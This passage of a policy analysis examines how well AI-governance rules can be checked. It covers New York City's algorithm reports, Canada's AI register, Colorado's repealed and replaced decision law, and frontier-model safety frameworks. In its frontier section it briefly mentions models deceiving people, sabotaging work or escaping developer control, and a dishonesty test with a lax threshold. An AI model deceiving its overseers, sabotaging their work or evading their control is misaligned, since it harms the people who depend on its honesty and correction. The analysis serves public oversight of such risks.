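When the task force finished, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, and agencies began reporting their tools each year. For 2020 they reported 23, but the city published only 16. The City of New York's report for 2021 gave two counts for each agency, and both totalled 21. Mayor Eric Adams abolished the officer's post in 2022, and the reports under Local Law 35 no longer give two counts. Foard attributed this to the change of legal basis. The omission may be harmless, because the new law requires agencies to report every qualifying tool, but readers lost the only figure that could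 have shown them whether anyone had removed entries between the agencies' submissions and the published list.

### The State Comptroller's two audits

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office later audited DCWP's enforcement of the hiring law, published an audit of the city's own AI in February 2023. The audit covered four agencies from January 2019 to November 2022. The findings appear in City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

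The education department had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to write personalised lesson plans. The Department of Probation had reported tools, but the city advised that they didn't need disclosing and left them out of the public list. Tools in a pilot phase could go unreported. Of the four agencies, only the Administration for Children's Services kept detailed records of its AI tools, so the others would have had trouble compiling a complete list.

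The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it used no AI itself but let approved private inspectors use it to examine building facades. It did not consider itself responsible for overseeing this use and kept no record of the tools. In 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked the technology office to look again at the department's report of zero tools, and the department still reported zero for 2025. That may well be correct, because Local Law 35 covers tools that an agency uses but not those used by the private inspectors it relies on. Either way, tenants can't learn from the register whether an inspector used AI to examine their building's facade.

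City Hall replied to the 2023 audit that much of it concerned the previous administration. It said that bringing the city's technology agencies together in one office had put it in a strong position to coordinate AI. The published list did grow afterwards:

| Year of use | Agencies reporting tools | Tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

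The list can grow because agencies use more tools, report them better or read the definition more loosely. The City Comptroller, a separate official from DiNapoli, took part for the first time in the latest round and listed Google Translate, which that office had used since January 2014. Other entries include automatic captions for Zoom meetings. Readers can't tell from these additions whether a more consequential tool is missing.

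In an August 2026 follow-up, DiNapoli's office found that the city had only "partially implemented" each of its three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. As of April, the technology office had not finished its procedures for approving tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias, and there was still no agreed definition of AI. DiNapoli told City & State that the city still had no complete inventory (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The auditors were also concerned that agencies reported their own tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary.

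The technology office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations. It also pointed to the record number of tools in its March report, but that number doesn't show whether the report was complete, which was the auditors' concern.

The City Council had already voted 48–0 in November 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office would assess tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and order corrections. The city was due to set it up by June 2026. By the end of that summer, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing about the office's work.

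### Canada's first federal register

The Government of Canada published its first AI Register in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. About 160 of the systems (39%) were in production, and 44% were still in development.

For *Bureaucratic Silences*, four researchers at the University of Toronto analysed every entry. They used the ADMAPS framework, which covers the algorithm and its data, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion left to staff. The lead author labelled recurring patterns in the descriptions, and all four discussed and revised the labels. They did not measure how often separate coders would have agreed, so another team might classify some entries differently. The basic counts come from the register's own columns and don't depend on these labels.

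About 86% of the systems are for government employees to use, but some also affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, searches records to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and a traveller may be stopped because of a match. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so readers can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a mandatory check.

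The researchers also found that departments rarely described how they trained staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Departments were often open about uncertainty in pilot projects but tended to present established systems as reliable, and many entries did not mention errors or limits at all. One system verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", which is little help to an applicant with a blurred photograph. About a quarter of entries did not specify the data.

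The study covers the register's entries, not the systems themselves. A department may train its officers well and never mention it, especially since none of the fields the researchers list covers training or human review. The omissions are therefore good evidence of what the public can learn from the register, but only weak evidence of how officials behave. Adding fields would fix some of this. New York's new question about autonomy is a start, though an agency that calls a tool "informative" is still reporting how its own staff use it.

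The researchers also looked for Chinook, software that Canada's immigration department uses to process applications for visas, work permits and study permits. Critics have raised concerns about Chinook for years, but the register has no entry under that name. The department may have excluded it or described it in other words, and an applicant cannot tell which from the register.

### Finding what is missing

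In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the country's public algorithm register. The organisations did not have to register every system, least of all every experiment, so the 5% figure does not measure how often they broke the rules. The total of 433 may also be too low, because the auditors relied on the organisations' answers. But the auditors asked about every system, not just those each organisation thought worth publishing, so their survey could reveal omissions that the register alone could not.

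The Dutch register has since grown to more than 1,000 entries. Some come from municipalities and other bodies outside the survey, so the total doesn't show how many of the 433 are now registered. The EU's AI Act will also require public authorities to record most high-risk systems in an EU database once its delayed rules apply, but the public won't be able to see entries for policing and border control.

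In Canada, a research centre at Western University keeps its own register of automated government tools. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites the centre's finding that only 4% of 303 tools had a published government assessment. Some of those tools were probably exempt from assessment, but the register still gives researchers specific tools to ask about.

Procurement records are an obvious place to look for more names, since buying software leaves a contract and a payment. New York makes it harder than necessary to match these records to register entries, because agencies don't have to report a contract's terms or price, or name subcontractors, as Foard confirmed in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024). If each entry included a contract number, anyone could list the software purchases that have no entry and ask the agency why.

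Contracts won't show every algorithm an agency uses. The city's 311 service translates text messages with a tool included in a larger Microsoft package, so the purchase may not mention translation. The child-protection model has no vendor, and Canadian departments built 43% of their registered systems themselves. Budgets can help identify systems built in-house, because an agency that builds models has to pay data scientists. People can use information requests to obtain internal manuals and emails, but they need some idea of what to ask for, and agencies can refuse to release sensitive records.

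A second list can also help researchers estimate how many systems are on neither list. Suppose a register has 86 tools, and a researcher who searches only contracts and budgets finds 60, of which 40 are in the register. The register includes two-thirds of the tools she found. If it includes the same share of all tools, there are about 86 ÷ ⅔ = 129 in total. The register is then missing about 43, including the 20 she found and about 23 on neither list. The estimate is too low if, as seems probable, well-documented tools are more likely to appear on both lists. Her search would also miss most in-house tools. Still, it would give the city an estimate of missing tools to dispute, which the register alone does not provide.

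The New York City Council (2025) also passed a bill requiring the city's new accountability office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment. Readers could compare this list with agencies' yearly reports. If an agency later left an assessed system out of its report, a reader could ask whether the agency had dropped the system or forgotten to list it. The comparison would not reveal a tool that the agency had kept off both lists.

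Omissions from a register are easier to spot when an agency needs permission to use a tool. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 959* (2026) describes a bill, still in committee, that would require the head of the city's schools to publish a yearly list of the algorithmic tools approved for use there. Parents and teachers often know which software a class uses. If it isn't on the list, either the school is using an unapproved tool or the list is wrong, and they could complain without proving which.

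## What legislatures put in place of the first rules

New York and Canada revised their rules while they were in effect. Colorado passed the first comprehensive American law on automated decisions in 2024 but repealed it in 2026, before it took effect. The replacement drops most of the companies' internal obligations but keeps much of what they must do for people they turn down.

Lawmakers may retreat from a rule because nobody can check it, because it costs too much, or because its opponents reject its purpose. People gave all three reasons in Colorado, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Better records can make a rule checkable, and more time can make it cheaper, but neither will satisfy someone who thinks the government shouldn't pursue the rule's aim.

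### The 2024 act

Colorado's original law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about areas such as jobs, housing, loans and medical care. Vendors and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which is unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a deployer could show this care by running a risk management programme consistent with a federal framework.

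Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment when they first used a system and every year afterwards. Vendors had to summarise their training data for customers and keep a public list of their systems. If a vendor discovered a risk of discrimination, it had 90 days to tell its customers and the state attorney general, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

Reasonable care would have been hard to check. Suppose a tenant-screening program accepts 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. To decide whether its vendor had been careless, the attorney general would need to know what the vendor had tested, what it had found, and whether it could have reduced the gap without making the program useless. Experts could reasonably disagree about the last point. The impact assessments would have given investigators a starting point, but companies would have assessed their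 own systems, as Canadian departments do.

### Two delays and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime". A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the state senate's majority leader promised businesses that they would revise it to "minimize unintended consequences". Kelley and Rogers recount these events in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* and treat them as a sign that legislators had acted too hastily.

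The revision took two years. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and several other politicians asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, a request xAI (2026) quoted in its complaint against the state. Legislators could not agree on amendments that year and moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. The replacement law later moved it to 1 January 2027.

xAI, the company that develops the Grok language model, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It claimed that the act violated freedom of speech, regulated business outside Colorado and was too vague. The act did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI argued that this exception wrote discrimination into law.

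The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argues that companies would adjust their systems to avoid liability until disparities between groups disappeared, and that this would itself be discrimination. Better audits would not resolve this objection, because they would reveal more disparities for companies to remove.

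Of xAI's claims, vagueness is the closest to an objection that nobody could check the rule. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, xAI argued that the act failed to define essential terms adequately and so invited "arbitrary enforcement". Clearer definitions might help both companies trying to comply and inspectors checking whether they have. But xAI was complaining that companies couldn't tell what the act required, and most of its other claims would apply even if the act were clear.

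The push for repeal began before the lawsuit, which probably hastened it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis released proposed replacement wording in March, the month before the suit. He had earlier set up a working group in response to complaints about the burden on business. One of the new bill's sponsors said it protected consumers while "not being onerous" on companies, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

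The evidence therefore suggests that cost and complexity were the legislature's main motive, while xAI and the federal government objected more to the act's purpose. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 act, so nobody had evidence that it was impossible to check. The objection in principle continued after repeal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in July 2026.

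### The old and new duties

Governor Polis signed Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It applies when software processes personal data and its output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, education, housing, credit, insurance or public benefits. To meet that standard, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

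| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; older discrimination laws still apply | The attorney general, with decision data, internal tests and expert advice |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None | The attorney general, from company documents |
| Impact assessment | At first use and yearly | None | The attorney general could see whether one existed, but would need the system to test its answers |
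| Public list of systems | Required | None | Anyone could read it, but would need another source to find omissions |
| Reporting discrimination risks | Within 90 days of discovery | None | The attorney general, who would need to learn from someone else what the company knew |
| Notice of automated decisions | Required | Required, though a prominent link is enough | Anyone can find a notice; a missing one may mean that the law doesn't apply |
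| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days | The applicant can see whether it arrived; the attorney general needs system records to see whether it is true |
| Correcting personal data | Required | On request, but not for scores or predictions | The applicant, from their own data |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" | The attorney general, from case files, training records and interviews |

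For at least three years, companies must keep the records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance. These may include version numbers and logs of changes to the software, which an investigator could use to find out which version assessed an applicant who complains a year later. New York's hiring law has no similar requirement.

### Where checking becomes easier

Colorado's definition is harder to avoid than New York's. The Manhattan firm that told its recruiters to treat a score as one factor among several would probably be covered in Colorado if the score changed who got an interview. Goodwin thinks the new definition may also cover more systems than the 2024 act's "substantial factor" test.

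Investigators would still need evidence if the firm said that its recruiters had ignored the score. The law lets the attorney general write presumptions and "objective indicators" for such cases. For example, the rules could presume that the score mattered whenever recruiters saw candidates ranked by it, and the firm would have to use its own logs to show otherwise. The attorney general's October draft contains a presumption about material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for a narrower one on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

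The new law also helps rejected applicants identify the software. On request, the deployer must tell them the software's name, version and vendor, and the types and sources of personal data it used, to the extent that the vendor has supplied this information. If several hundred applicants shared the answers they received, a journalist or researcher could start a list of which employers use which tools, which researchers in New York could not compile.

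Vendors must give deployers the information needed for these disclosures. They may withhold trade secrets but must tell the deployer when they do, so an investigator at least knows whom to ask.

### Where the law asks for less

These improvements mostly concern paperwork owed to individuals. The 2026 act no longer requires anyone to look for discrimination across all applicants. Companies also have little reason under the act to keep results by race or sex, because their records only have to show that they met the remaining duties. A landlord could send every notice on time while its software rejected one group far more often than another, and the notices would not reveal it.

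Even the explanation may contain little. The act requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the software played, but doesn't expressly require the reasons for the software's output. A landlord might write:

> We declined your application. We considered a score from a tenant-screening program together with other information.

An applicant would learn that a program had scored her, but not why it scored her badly. The 2024 act would have required companies to tell her the main reasons, and the EU's top court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. The attorney general's rules have to set out how companies should make these disclosures, and the attorney general could use them to demand more detail.

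The right to correction has a similar limit. Suppose the program confused the applicant with another woman of the same name who had been evicted. She can have the eviction removed from her data, but the act doesn't require the landlord to correct the score that resulted from it. For that, she needs a person to reconsider the decision, which the landlord has to offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The landlord may have let the flat to someone else before anyone decides what that phrase means.

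If a review does happen, the act requires the reviewer to have training, authority to change the decision, access to relevant evidence and enough information to understand the software. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". An inspector can check the training from records, but would have to examine individual cases to find out whether a reviewer had thought about them.

The act does not cover a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize" or organise information for human review. A language model that condenses each CV into a paragraph might therefore be exempt, even if its summaries consistently made some applicants sound less capable. An employer could replace a covered scoring tool with such a summariser, and a rejected applicant would receive no notice of the change or the summary.

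### Industry's case and the critics' case

Business groups argue that the new law still requires too much too soon. At a hearing on the draft rules on 26 October, technology and banking groups warned about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the office hasn't defined the phrase and that the statement doesn't bind the office later.

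Crenshaw also complains that the office has published no quantitative analysis of what compliance would cost. This criticism is fair, but the lack of an official estimate also weakens the claim that the costs are excessive.

The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), objects that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also criticises the act's exemptions. The act treats most insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms, and it exempts most healthcare bodies except when they make decisions about jobs. But Goodwin notes that the legislature removed the 2024 exemptions for banks and credit unions, so some industries now have more duties than before.

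Goodwin also argues that companies may keep testing their software even though the act no longer requires it. If an applicant sues for discrimination under older laws, a court must divide the fault between vendor and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A company that expects to defend itself in court therefore has a reason to test. But the judge in the *Mobley* case let Workday withhold bias tests it had run to obtain legal advice, so such tests might never reach the public or the applicants.

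Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year and assumed it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. The department already has consumer protection staff, but this is a small addition for a law that covers hiring, lending and renting across the state.

Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, if a fix is possible and the violation wasn't knowing or repeated. A business that sends no explanations can therefore wait for a warning and then start sending them. The attorney general must report the number of cases and warnings each January, which would let the public see whether anyone was enforcing the law. But the section containing both the warning period and the reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030. Unless the legislature renews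 it, there will probably be only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

The new act is easier to check in the cases it still covers, especially when an applicant receives no explanation or wants to know which software a company used. But it is simpler mostly because it requires less. It also removed the duty to keep a public list, one of the few duties in the 2024 act whose results an outsider could have read without asking the company. The legislature could have kept that list without keeping the harder duty of reasonable care.

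### When Colorado can start enforcing

The act's official start date is still 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt rules by then. His office published a first draft on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and a revised draft in October that kept the January date.

On 27 April 2026, with the parties' agreement, a federal magistrate judge in the xAI case barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session. The order also bars investigations, and it covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Its wording is not limited to violations by xAI, so it seems to protect every company.

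By mid-November 2026, xAI had not made that request. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), read the order as setting a deadline of 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the new act. But the order can also be read as giving xAI 28 days from the adoption of the final rules for whichever act is in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case fits the second reading better, because it shows no motion in June and no complaint that xAI had missed a deadline.

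On that reading, if the attorney general adopts final rules on 31 December, xAI can file as late as 28 January. If the court then rules on 1 April, the attorney general can act only on violations after 15 April. Since January, companies would have had a legal duty that nobody could enforce. The court could lift the order sooner, and xAI might drop the case, since the legislature has removed many of the provisions it challenged.

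### California's narrower threshold

California's privacy regulator has written its own rules on automated decisions, which businesses must also follow from 1 January 2027. The rules exclude many smaller companies, whereas Colorado's law has no general size limit. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by involving a person, but that person must know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The Manhattan firm's recruiters, who never open applications with low scores, would fail this test. As in New York, an investigator would need the firm's logs to prove it.

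People covered by the California rules have more rights than they would in Colorado. They can ask for the software's specific output, such as their score, and how the business used it. They can do this whether or not the decision went against them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Businesses must also usually let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person.

One exception will be hard to check. An employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Someone has to test the software for bias to know whether the exception applies, but an applicant who is refused an opt-out has no published audit to consult.

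Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from automated hiring systems for four years, including data about individual applicants. This data is more useful to someone investigating bias than Colorado's compliance records, because it can show whom the software favoured. The rules also let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results.

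The regulator seems to have narrowed the threshold in the privacy rules because of cost. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially assisted a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the burden. The change did not make compliance easier to check, because an inspector now has to establish that a manager did not really take part in a decision, whereas under the draft the question would have been whether software had helped the manager.

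### Europe waits for technical standards

The EU's AI Act requires vendors of "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

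When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. The standards matter because the act is general. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", for example, but gives no method for measuring it. One vendor of hiring software might count how many recommended candidates stay for a year, while another counts how often its scores agree with recruiters' opinions. Each could declare its software accurate, and an inspector would have no agreed basis for contradicting either.

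Of the three cases, the EU's delay is the best evidence that lawmakers changed a rule because it was not ready to be checked. The Commission also wanted to cut costs, since companies that prepared without standards might have to do the work twice. The amendment was part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law, and Goodwin treats both the delay and Colorado's repeal as part of a broader reaction against overregulation. But unlike Colorado, the EU postponed the main duties instead of deleting them, which suggests that its legislators still accepted their purpose.

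The Commission had originally proposed letting the duties start earlier if the standards were ready. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier for businesses to plan around, but the duties could now begin before the standards are ready. The delay also leaves job applicants less protected, because the act largely exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Vendors have therefore had another 16 months to sell hiring software that may never have to meet those duties.

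## Safety documents that frontier developers must publish

The rules that Colorado repealed and the EU postponed concern software that makes decisions about individuals. California, New York and the EU have also brought in rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These rules deal mainly with disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developer's central duty is to write a safety document and follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on this approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law.

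### Who is covered and what they owe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains one must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A "large" developer, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

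The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and published nothing would break the law without facing them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The original bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Legislators replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) of $500 million (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026)). Unlike California, New York is creating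 a dedicated office, inside its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules. It will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed it. The others must show that they comply in some other way.

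| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each model | The framework and a report on each model | Summaries, where publishing them helps to reduce risk |
| What goes to the regulator | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | The full framework, a report on each model and incident reports |
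| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | General labour law | The EU's whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

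The figures for New York's penalties come from a comparison in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and those for the EU's come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a penalty of up to €300 million in the EU, and $1 million for a single violation in California.

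### Estimating a model's training compute

Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how much computing went into a model: its parameters, the adjustable values inside it, and its training tokens, the fragments of text it learned from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. That gives a simple formula:

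training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is well below California's threshold and nearly four times the EU's. Two inspectors with the same training records should arrive at almost the same figure, but they could easily disagree about whether a hiring score had "substantially assisted" a recruiter.

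Outsiders usually have less information, because many leading developers keep both numbers secret. The formula can also mislead, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so putting the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

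A regulator can check the number of operations a developer reports against the developer's hardware. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Electricity and cloud computing bills would show whether the chips ran for 90 days.

The harder cases lie near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. The model generates 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts, and training on all of them adds 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. But generating the attempts took another 0.3 × 10²⁵, at two operations per parameter per token. If those operations count, the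 total is 10.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes generating the attempts, but the wording doesn't settle the point.

When one company fine-tunes (further trains) another's model, it may be unclear whether SB 53 covers either of them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it, and another adds 1 × 10²⁵. The act counts both the original training and the additions, so the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations and the result is a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", and neither company used 10²⁶ operations itself, so each could argue that it has no obligations under the act.

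Developers can stay below California's threshold by using distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% of the threshold, even if the model picks up many of the larger one's abilities. Under the recitals of the EU's act, the computing used to generate artificial training data also counts. Generating all 10 trillion tokens with a 500-billion-parameter model would add 10²⁵ operations and put the small model above the EU's threshold.

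California's legislators anticipated some of this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider how easily people other than the developer can verify who is covered, a question that New York City's hiring law did not address. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope but agrees that its value depends partly on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date. The EU's act goes further by requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so readers don't have to work out for themselves which models qualify.

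### Promises that developers write themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics. These include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for such a model, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act lets the developer decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow its own framework.

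A developer that makes precise promises takes a greater legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The frameworks that xAI and OpenAI published in 2025, before SB 53, show the difference. xAI said it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Researchers with access to the model can run the public version of the test and compare their result with the promise. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An investigator could find out whether OpenAI's internal safety group had reviewed the safeguards, but would have no agreed way to show that they were insufficient.

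xAI's promise is easy to check but undemanding, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. A developer could write something both stricter and checkable:

> Before each release, we will run test T on the final model. If the model succeeds in more than 10% of trials, we will not release it until our safeguards bring the rate below 1%. We will publish both results on the day of release.

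Even this lets the developer influence the result, because it depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The developer would also have to state how many attempts make up a trial and which tools the model may use.

In 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the companies generally had not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept. The study graded only the written frameworks, so a company with a low score could still have kept all its commitments.

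In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation of a breach, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it tried to deceive people or sabotage their work. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had published the framework and the model's safety report, but OpenAI had better evidence of what it had meant by the disputed wording.

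A developer can also change its promises, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. If a new model exceeds a limit on 1 June, the developer could raise the limit that day and tell the public on 1 July. Publication would at least show critics what had changed, and they could press the developer to explain why it raised a limit just before a release.

The EU's Code gives developers less freedom. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the office can object.

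### Why legislators left the standard open

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, he argued that the bill did not suit the pace of technological change. He then convened a group of researchers and policy experts, whose 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

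Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend that approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that companies have much of the relevant expertise, and that a government that fixes its rules too early may be stuck with ineffective ones. They would rather let developers design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence and have public bodies verify it. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

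The worry about outdated standards is serious. If a law had named a particular test in 2024, developers might now have to run one that all new models pass or all fail, and an inspector would learn nothing from the results. But a legislature could make promises checkable by requiring every framework to name a test, a result that triggers action and a deadline, while letting the developer choose them. New York's new office might be able to impose a similar requirement through its rules, without waiting for the legislature.

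Supporters also point out that a public commitment makes lying riskier. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that quietly broke a voluntary promise used to risk little more than embarrassment, but under SB 53 it risks a penalty unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The deterrent works best for specific claims, because an investigator can disprove "we ran this test before release" from the company's records but would struggle to disprove "our safeguards are robust".

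Verification is the weaker half of the design so far. SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a model, and Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a firm requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

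### What the public cannot read

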